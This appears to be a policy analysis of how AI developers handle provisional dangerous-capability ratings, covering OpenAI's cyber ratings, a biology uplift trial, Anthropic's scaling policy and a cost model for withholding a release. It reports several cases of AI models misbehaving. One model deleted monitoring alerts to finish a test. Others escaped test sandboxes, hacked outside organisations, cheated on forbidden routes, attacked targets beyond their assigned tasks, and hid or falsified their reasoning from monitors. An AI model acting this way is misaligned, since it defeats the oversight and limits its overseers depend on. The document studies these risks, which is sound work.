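OpenAI warned about High, its next cybersecurity threshold, before any of its models had a provisional rating at that level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, reported scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) called this likely, a stronger claim than OpenAI's "could".

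The steep rise did not by itself lead to a higher rating. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI launched with a High rating for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to cause widespread damage or avoid detection. It tested each skill with a separate benchmark. OpenAI considers success on all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because real targets are harder than the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach the preset score on all three, so the company could no longer rule out a High rating.

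The model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional capture-the-flag challenges and scored slightly higher on flaws in web applications, 90% against 87%. It improved clearly in simulated networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. OpenAI counted a scenario as complete if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

In one scenario, the model triggered so many alerts that the test stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI's testers had not intended this route, and the model failed once they closed it. But finding it took real hacking skill, so OpenAI was right to report it.

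Irregular's results, which OpenAI included in the system card, gave less reason for alarm. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.2-thinking, a general-purpose model that Irregular ran with different software, had scored 100%. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than both at finding and exploiting flaws. It also solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, where Astra later completed almost every task. A reviewer could reasonably have concluded from these results that GPT-5.3-Codex was probably below High, but OpenAI rated it High because it could not be certain of that.

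The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitored conversations for signs of attacks. Logged-in users had access to the advanced functions by default, but those who frequently used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. This was a mild form of withholding, since it restricted some users without delaying the release.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model was the first to hit "high" for cybersecurity, but he didn't mention the uncertainty. Fortune (2026) quoted his statement alongside the company's admission that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

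By August 2026, OpenAI described later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as assessed at the High threshold, without the earlier caveat. This supports its December forecast that models would soon reach that level. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had already reached it, but if that model's rating was premature, it was probably only by a few months.

### A laboratory test of the biology ratings

For all three 2025 models, it was still unknown how much AI helps people with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks, using harmless materials, on tasks that resemble the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also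 use AI models.

The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% without AI), but the difference could be due to chance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked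 steps.

At the start, participants could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The safety classifiers were switched off. The trial therefore bears most directly on Opus 4. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent or distinguish Deep Think from the rest of the Gemini series.

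The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect, so its result does not refute the 2025 ratings. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. None of the developers specifies in its thresholds how large an increase would count as significant help, so people could have disagreed about the ratings even with a precise estimate.

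The participants also differed from the attackers developers worry about, who might try harder or have more experience. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly because newer models and better tools could help people more.

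But the trial does not confirm the ratings either. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that AI could enable a novice to make a weapon. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, much as the experts who tested ChatGPT agent had feared. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial is good evidence that high benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness to beginners, and it makes it look unlikely that models had a very large effect on novices' performance in mid-2025.

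Developers would have faced a long delay if they had waited for this evidence. The trial was still under way when OpenAI and Google made their decisions that summer, and the results came out nine months after the release of Opus 4. Google used preliminary results from what was probably the same trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The trial it described compared novices with and without AI and had funding from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, which also helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues.

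### Models held back for other reasons

Developers also held back two models in 2026 for reasons largely unrelated to unfinished capability tests. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of abilities the model had already demonstrated. Further testing might have shown more precisely what it could do, but would not have removed the reason for the restriction. Anthropic would need stronger safeguards or better-prepared defenders before it could safely widen access.

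In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The model had failed to meet a standard of behaviour, so a lower capability rating would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI would have to change the model or the controls around it and then repeat the tests.

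Google settled Deep Think's rating by analyzing the same model further, without having to change it. A rating is provisional if more evidence about the existing model could lift it, whereas a model that has failed a standard has to improve first. A case can also move from one kind to the other. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August because of capabilities the model might have, then limited its release in September because of what it had shown it could do.

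### The record so far

| Model | What the developer could not rule out | What the developer did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | That it needed ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse | Released it under ASL-3 | Open |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High in biology | Released it with the safeguards for High | Open; OpenAI gave later models the same precautionary rating |
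| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Google's Critical Capability Level for weapons | Released it with added safeguards | Google placed it below the level, but had changed the definition in the meantime |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High in cybersecurity | Released it with monitoring and some identity checks | Open; OpenAI rated later models High |
| Astra (August 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity | Paused some internal work, then limited the release | OpenAI confirmed the rating |

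Developers have resolved only two of the table's five cases, confirming one provisional rating and overturning the other. These two are not a random sample, because companies choose which doubts to publish, and even a random sample of two would be consistent with anywhere from about 1% to 99% of provisional ratings proving correct. In both cases, the company that gave the rating also decided whether it had been right. The table also can't include dangerous capabilities that went unnoticed, since a developer that misses one has no provisional rating to report.

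## The costs of holding a model back and of not waiting

A developer that gives a model a provisional rating doesn't yet know whether the rating is right, but has to decide whether to release the model while testing continues. Withholding the model over a false alarm deprives people of it needlessly, while releasing it after failing to detect that it crossed a risk threshold can expose them to serious harm.

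### Comparing the losses

Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *h* the expected weekly harm from releasing such a model without stronger safeguards, and *d* the weekly cost of delay. If testing takes *T* weeks, releasing the model now has an expected cost of *p* × *h* × *T*, while holding it back costs *d* × *T*. Holding back is better when

*p* × *h* × *T* > *d* × *T*, which gives *p* > *d*/*h*

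The number of weeks cancels out. Slower testing makes both choices more expensive but doesn't change which one is cheaper.

Suppose *d* is 1, *h* is 10 and testing takes four weeks. These numbers are invented, and the units could be anything, such as millions of dollars. In the earlier benchmark example, the probability was 60% after a strong result and 3% after a weak one.

| Probability (*p*) | Weekly harm (*h*) | Cost of releasing | Cost of holding | Cheaper choice |
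|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 24 | 4 | Hold |
| 3% | 10 | 1.2 | 4 | Release |
| 60% | 100 | 240 | 4 | Hold |
| 3% | 100 | 12 | 4 | Hold |

When *h* is 10, the break-even probability is 10%, so whether the developer should hold the model back depends on the benchmark result. When *h* is 100, the break-even probability is 1%, so the developer should hold the model back after either result.

The answer therefore depends on *h*, which developers know least about. Tests give them some basis for estimating *p*, and sales forecasts help with *d*, but *h* depends on rare events. If a dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of enabling an attack that does 100,000 units of damage, *h* is 10, but it rises to 100 if the chance is 1 in 1,000. Nobody can tell these chances apart by watching for attacks, because ruling out a weekly chance of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take almost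 3,000 weeks, or about 58 years, without an attack.

Formal risk assessment has the same problem. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. They recommend building safety margins into thresholds and erring on the side of safety when data are limited.

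The formula partly supports this advice. If a developer thinks *h* is equally likely to be 10 or 100, it should use the average, 55, which lowers the break-even probability to about 1.8%, so it would hold the model back even at 3%. The average depends mostly on the high estimate, so uncertainty about *h* is usually a reason for more caution. But anyone could justify holding back any model by proposing a large enough *h*, so the developer needs good reasons for its highest estimate.

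### Limited release, further tests and reversibility

Developers can also release the model only to vetted users. Suppose this would prevent 90% of the harm and avoid half the cost of delay. If *h* is 10, limited release has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between about 6% and 50%. If *p* is 20%, four weeks of limited release would cost 2.8, compared with 4 for holding the model back and 8 for releasing it to everyone.

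Anthropic chose this option for Claude Mythos Preview. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and that Anthropic offered them $100 million in credits to check their systems. The aim was to fix flaws before models of similar ability became available to everyone, including attackers. If the organisations succeed, *h* will be lower when that happens, so a delay is worth more if defenders can use the time.

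The formula also leaves out what the developer may learn from further tests. Suppose the model would be in use for a year and four weeks of testing will show for certain whether it is above the threshold. If it is, the developer will keep it off the market for the other 48 weeks. With *p* at 3% and *h* at 10, the expected costs over the year are:

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release the model and stop testing | 15.6 |
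| Hold the model during testing, then decide | 5.4 |
| Release the model during testing and withdraw it if necessary | 2.6 |

Further testing is worthwhile here even though the early result was weak. The best option is the third plan, testing the model while people use it, but this works only if the developer can withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access, but it can't recall published weights because other people have copies. The third plan would then be no better than the first, so the developer should finish testing before it publishes the weights. In this example, the break-even probability is 10% for a hosted model and less than 1% for published weights.

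Even a company that hosts its model can't undo all the effects of releasing it. Attackers keep any exploits they have already obtained, and withdrawing the model is harder once customers depend on it.

The calculation also assumes that four weeks of testing will settle the question, which it may not. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this state, in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, a "grey zone". If a developer kept a model off the market for a whole year because its tests were inconclusive, the loss in the invented example would be 52, compared with an expected loss of 15.6 from releasing it. Anthropic avoided such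 a delay by releasing Opus 4 with safeguards.

### What early withholding costs

Defenders lose a useful tool when a developer withholds a model that is good at finding security flaws. Understanding AI reports that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Until defenders have such a model, they will probably leave many such flaws unfixed. Attackers don't have the model either, so the loss matters most if they can get a similar one elsewhere.

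Nick Mo, the chief executive of Ridge Security, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that models with published weights had similar capabilities to Astra, and that attackers were already using versions with the refusals removed. He argued that restricting access only makes things harder for legitimate customers. Mo runs a security company, and the article gives no test results to support his claim.

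Freely available models probably did not match Astra. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models, about six or seven months behind American ones. A model that far behind Astra would be closer to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February. It could still help an attacker, so Mo's point about defenders has some merit.

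A company that delays a release may also lose customers to rivals with comparable models. However, ChinaTalk argues that if American companies delayed releases together, they would probably keep their lead over China and might even extend it. Chinese developers learn from American models by training on their answers and copying proven methods. Without this help, they would be about 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The American companies would lose revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese ones.

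This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't help a company that delays alone, because its customers can switch to another American developer the same day.

Stronger safeguards can disrupt users' work even after a model is released. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections could interrupt long tasks and work unrelated to security. According to Axios, ChatGPT users may have to review flagged actions, while tasks running through OpenAI's API stop. A business that runs an automated process overnight might find it unfinished in the morning. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately intended, but did not estimate in its announcement how often the safeguards would interrupt work.

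False alarms can also make people less willing to believe later warnings. In 2019, OpenAI initially released only a weaker version of its GPT-2 model because it feared that larger versions would help spread misinformation. Understanding AI calls that concern overblown. Karnofsky worries that if a company slowed down without convincing evidence of danger, people would see it as "crying wolf".

Suppose each false alarm does 5 units of damage to a developer's credibility. In the four-week example with *h* at 10, this raises the break-even probability from 10% to 20%. The developer should then require stronger evidence before holding a model back, but still far less than proof.

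There is little evidence about how large this cost is. Seven years after the GPT-2 episode, Understanding AI still found Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview credible. A missed threshold crossing that led to a major attack would also destroy trust, probably much faster than a delay that proved unnecessary.

A sensibly cautious developer will inevitably have some false alarms. If the break-even probability is 10%, the developer should hold back a model that has a 20% chance of being above the threshold. Four out of five such models will turn out to be below it, but the decision will have been right each time. Critics who count every false alarm as a mistake are asking the developer to accept more missed crossings.

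### The risks of waiting for a full evaluation

If a developer waits for a final rating before taking precautions, its staff may use a dangerous model for weeks without adequate protection. The attack on Hugging Face took place during testing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that three Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, also hacked outside organisations after reaching the internet from a test environment.

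Anthropic had an earlier warning with Mythos Preview. Its researchers asked an early version of the model to try to escape a secure test environment and message one of them, Sam Bowman. It did both, according to Understanding AI, and then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked.

The danger of using a model internally depends on its behaviour as well as its capabilities. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left open a forbidden way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, whereas Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack simulated targets outside its assigned task, so OpenAI can't rely on good behaviour alone.

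Waiting for the final rating before restricting a model could also undermine the evaluation. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used widely inside AI companies might be able to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about those successors' safety. A developer that uses a new model to help write tests or analyse results therefore has a reason to restrict it before the rating is final.

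Such precautions are usually less burdensome than delaying a release. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra used a lot of computing power, but the work could continue. Because *d* is lower for these restrictions, their break-even point is also lower, and they can be worthwhile at a probability that would not justify delaying a launch.

Theft is harder to guard against. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or control how people use it.

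Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic could protect its weights from the most capable attackers any time soon. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers for future models. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. GovAI notes that this level of security is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

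Anthropic has since strengthened its defences. It trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is a lot of work, but it also means Anthropic had many weaknesses. All this suggests that a determined attacker might be able to steal a frontier model, but it isn't evidence that anyone has.

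The longer a model is ready but unreleased, the more a company stands to gain by ending the tests early. Part of the problem is that the company bears most of the loss from delay but only some of the harm from a dangerous release. Suppose *d* is 1 and *h* is 10, but 90% of the harm would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would use an *h* of 1, so its break-even probability would be 100%. It would release the model unless certain that the model was above the threshold.

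Karnofsky gives some evidence of this from inside Anthropic. He writes that the company's risk assessment seemed to be under "distortive pressure" as it prepared for the next level of safeguards. GovAI explains that declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to do so. A strict rule can therefore make people less willing to find that a model has crossed a threshold. Developers can reduce this pressure by starting affordable precautions early, so that less depends on the final rating.

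John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, wants outside oversight of AI companies instead of self-policing. After OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra, he told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies had called for safeguards more than a year earlier and then failed to put them in place.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier policy's implied commitment to pause, arguing that a careful company could make the world less safe by stopping while others continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

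In the formula, competition reduces the harm that withholding a model can prevent. Suppose attackers could do 80% of the same damage with a rival's model. Withholding would then prevent only 2 of the 10 units of weekly harm, and the break-even probability would rise from 10% to 50%. This reasoning holds for a single company whose rivals will release their models whatever it does. But if every company reasons this way, each may decide that its own model adds little harm while the total remains just as high.

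Karnofsky objects to pausing for reasons besides competition. He accepts that a pause might be worthwhile if it persuaded the rest of the world to take the danger seriously. But he thinks companies will spend a long time unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high, and he expects a pause during that time to look like a false alarm. He also wants companies to get as much safety as they can for each unit of "business pain", because costly measures with small benefits could turn people against safety work in general. He does not rule out a company pausing alone to sound the alarm if the evidence and the political situation change.

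Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. It will delay if it has, or is about to develop, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race where one competitor lacks strong safety measures, which is when the pressure to continue would be greatest.

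GovAI agrees that the competitive problem is real and had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But it argues that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act, and that a published report admitting to unacceptable risk would not get the same reaction. GovAI also thinks Anthropic's own logic implies that it should campaign harder for regulation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company can always point to a worse competitor. The old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. He reads the new policy as letting Anthropic cross a threshold first, and he thinks this will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He still credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had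 to break the old commitment.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

Other critics dispute Karnofsky's view of politics. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that political support for a slowdown depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, and that if competition forces Anthropic to abandon useful safety measures, it should say so as loudly as it can. Another replied that Anthropic was already helping to make regulation possible by publishing its risks and inviting outside review. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the policy, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound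 the company. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected major changes and had described escape clauses in his earlier writing.

The argument against one company pausing alone is much stronger for an open-ended halt than for a few weeks of testing. Karnofsky worried about a pause that might last years, long enough for a cautious company to fall far behind. A four-week delay is short compared with the six- or seven-month gap that ChinaTalk estimates between American and Chinese developers. A company that waited four weeks could lose sales to its closest rivals, but it would probably still be able to do safety research.

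Anthropic's conduct supports this distinction. Its six-week training delay came nine months after the policy change and pushed back its next model until at least January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). UA.News reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security progress. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had good reason to avoid disappointing investors.

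Smaller research projects continued during the delay, so it was not a full pause. thezvi had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay probably does not meet that condition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, and did not claim that voluntary delays were enough.

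### What keeping a model internal leaves unsolved

By November 2026, some employees doubted that their companies could ever safely release their most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for their own use, and some people wanted them to stop training new ones.

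Delaying a release would not solve two problems described in the sources. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy the people and programs that monitor them. Developers who rely on that reasoning to spot dangerous behaviour would lose one of their main safeguards.

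Mills does not name her sources or describe the tests in detail, so outsiders can't judge how common these failures are. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied that there was a problem. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that its responsibility begins in training and covers how it uses its own models.

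Anthropic is right about this, since the risks of theft and unauthorised action remain. If employees use the model for AI research, it may have access to the company's most sensitive systems. A company that relies heavily on the model may be more exposed to misaligned behaviour than most of its customers would be.

Keeping models internal also changes who benefits from them. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. A developer that can use its best model this way loses less from a delay than defenders and researchers outside the company, who have to do without it. It may then be too willing to withhold the model. A company that ignores harm to others may make the opposite mistake and release a model too readily. Several employees told Mills they feared executives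 would put profit ahead of safety, which could happen whether a company withholds a model or releases it.

Amodei has proposed that companies assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. According to UA.News, he wants the law to require this, with independent experts inside the companies checking how well they follow the rules. His proposal would cover the period when the Hugging Face attack took place.

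Anthropic already has a more limited duty under its own policy. When it determines that an internal model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk assessment. The duty always applies to models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In other cases, Anthropic decides for itself whether the additional risk is significant, and its employees may have been using the model for some time before it decides.

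## How a provisional decision is explained to outsiders

Outsiders usually learn about a worrying test result in an unreleased model only if the developer chooses to tell them. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, testing was still under way, and readers of the announcement had access to neither the model nor the results. OpenAI had good reason to keep some of the evidence secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a hardened system could help attackers do the same. The company was also judging its own product against a threshold it had written.

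Finishing the tests would make the evidence more complete, but the developer would still hold it. A developer that wants outsiders to believe a provisional rating has to give them something they can check or use, and what that is depends on the audience.

### What each audience needs to know

The public mainly needs to know what the finding means. Many people will read "cannot rule out" as "has found", as some journalists did with Astra. A developer can reduce this confusion by saying at the start that it has not decided whether the model crosses the threshold, and by explaining whether anyone is at risk in the meantime. OpenAI used the right phrase early in its notice, but it described the Critical level only in technical terms that most readers would not understand, such as "functional zero-day exploits".

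In its notice, OpenAI did not say whether its current service would change, when the new model would arrive or which functions it would restrict. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models need this information to plan.

Organisations that run important computer systems need a warning whether or not they are OpenAI customers, because attackers may soon have similar tools. Matt Sayar of the security firm ArmorCode told Infosecurity Magazine that slower releases can help, but that organisations must also keep patching critical systems. They lose little by acting on a provisional finding, since installing updates is useful even if the rating is a false alarm.

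Bowen and colleagues recommend that when security prevents full public disclosure, companies share their detailed methods and results with government bodies such as AI safety institutes, which can then verify them. Officials also need enough time to protect their own systems and warn the owners of vulnerable software.

Outside testers need direct access to a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that government agencies and independent evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards switched on, possibly because they couldn't get another version. Testers also need to know which scaffolds and how much compute the developer has already tried, or they may use a short visit to repeat its work. Their results are more useful to others if they can publish them without the developer's permission.

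### The reasons OpenAI gave

In its notice, OpenAI wrote that it was important to be transparent with the public and with the safety and security communities about a "potential shift in capabilities". This is a good reason for publishing early, and the notice gave defenders almost four weeks' warning before the release. But OpenAI was much less open about its evidence than about its conclusion.

OpenAI also pointed out that it had first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before any model approached this level, so anyone could compare the notice with a definition of Critical that was older than Astra. The 2023 date makes the rules sound more settled than they were, though, because OpenAI had already rewritten the framework once and was about to announce another rewrite. Readers knew the threshold but not which test scores OpenAI would treat as a sign that a model was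 near it.

The company then cited a precedent. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it had described how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts. "We are applying the same principle here," it wrote of Astra. OpenAI had acted on unfinished evidence in the biology case, but that case was a poor guide to what would happen with Astra. It concerned the lower threshold, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with extra safeguards. OpenAI has never confirmed or withdrawn the biology rating, so someone who relied on the precedent might have expected Astra's rating to stay provisional for more than a year, but OpenAI settled it in 25 days.

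Finally, OpenAI listed the steps it was taking, most of which concerned its own security, such as isolated test environments and monitoring. For outside checks, it promised to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" but named none and set no dates. Apollo Research later had three days with the model, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not complete some of its planned tests. Nobody can say whether this fell short of the promise, because OpenAI had not said how much access it would give.

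OpenAI also briefed the White House. The company "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release," an official told Axios. The public notice did not mention a delayed release, which customers would have found useful to know about. The official did not tell Axios when the briefing took place or whether anyone in the government had seen test results, so the statement does not show that the government checked the finding.

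### Reasons to doubt the claim

Outsiders could not test OpenAI's claim on the day it appeared, and the claim's wording made it hard to test later. If a company claims that its model broke into a browser, an expert can ask to see the exploit. But "cannot rule out" describes the state of the company's own evidence, so even if Astra had turned out to be far below Critical, OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had not known this in August.

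A reviewer could still check the claim, but would have to see what evidence OpenAI held on 6 August, including the results of any test that could have cleared the model. A developer could deposit its dated results with a government institute or an auditor, which could later report whether they supported the finding. This would not help attackers. OpenAI announced no such arrangement.

John Strand, the security company owner who objected to self-policing, also told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies had shown "again and again" that people cannot simply assume they will do the right thing. One reply is that OpenAI volunteered an inconvenient finding and restricted its own work because of it. If a company that admits a doubt gets worse press than one that stays silent, others will learn to stay silent. But Strand is right to object to self-policing, even if OpenAI behaved well in this case,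 because the company decided whether to publish, what to leave out and whom to invite in. Another developer with a more alarming result could use the same freedom to say nothing.

A warning about a model can also serve as advertising for it, because a model that might break into hardened systems will interest people who defend them. OpenAI wrote in the same notice that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

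People had the same suspicion in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and released only a small version. The company said it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others and generate spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, other researchers had built and released a copy.

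The GPT-2 episode is more useful as a lesson about OpenAI's rules than about its motives. In 2019, OpenAI had no published capability threshold, so nobody could say what finding justified withholding GPT-2 or what finding would end the restriction. With Astra, it had a threshold but still had not said what would lift the rating. The GPT-2 episode can't settle OpenAI's motives, because a company that sincerely feared misuse and one that wanted attention could both have acted this way. The absence of obvious misuse also doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake, since OpenAI could not have known the outcome in February 2019.

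The August notice would also have been an unusual advertisement, because it contained no scores, price or release date, although a vague hint of danger can attract attention.

### Whether cost or confirmation makes the claim more credible

A company's willingness to lose money can be evidence that it believes its own warning. This is good evidence only if a company that did not believe the warning would have been much less willing to accept the same loss.

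Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or seeking publicity. A sincere company would accept a month's delay 80% of the time, and a publicity-seeker 20% of the time. Seeing the delay should raise the outsider's estimate of the probability that the company is sincere from 50% to 80%. But if anticipation of the release makes up for most of the lost sales, a publicity-seeker might accept the delay 60% of the time, and seeing it would raise the estimate only to 57%.

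Astra's delay was a fairly weak signal by this standard, because OpenAI attributed part of it to the attack on Hugging Face and would have accepted that part whatever it thought of Astra. The restrictions on Astra itself are better evidence, although outsiders have only OpenAI's word for how much it gave up by imposing them. Even a delay that hurts a company's business shows at most that the company believed its claim, not that the tests behind the claim were sound.

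OpenAI's confirmation on 1 September added little on its own because it came from the same interested party. Irregular's tests and the flaws that software maintainers could check for themselves were more helpful because they did not rest on OpenAI's word alone.

Even a well-supported confirmation does not show that the August warning was justified at the time, because a careless warning can turn out to be right. Readers can therefore learn little about a developer's judgement from a single case. They would learn more from a long series of notices if the developer publicly resolved each one. If nearly all of its provisional ratings proved correct, the developer might be waiting too long to issue them, and if almost none did, its warnings would carry little information.

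### Independent checks and who controls them

AISI published its most informative check on Astra on 1 December 2026, almost four months after OpenAI's first notice. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrative control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

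The models started with a connection to the network, no login details for its systems and a single goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success. This result is relevant to the second half of the Critical definition, which covers new kinds of attack. OpenAI's own published results had supported that half least.

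AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled a Windows security feature because it did not work well with the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as far as elicitation goes, but the router mistake made the task easier than AISI intended and could have inflated the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

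AISI can run such tests only if companies give it their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute has no legal power to compel access and would need legislation to get it.

AISI's dependence on others for access to new models became obvious in September. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on the 22nd, and two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official defended it by saying "they're American companies". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the report to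 Bloomberg.

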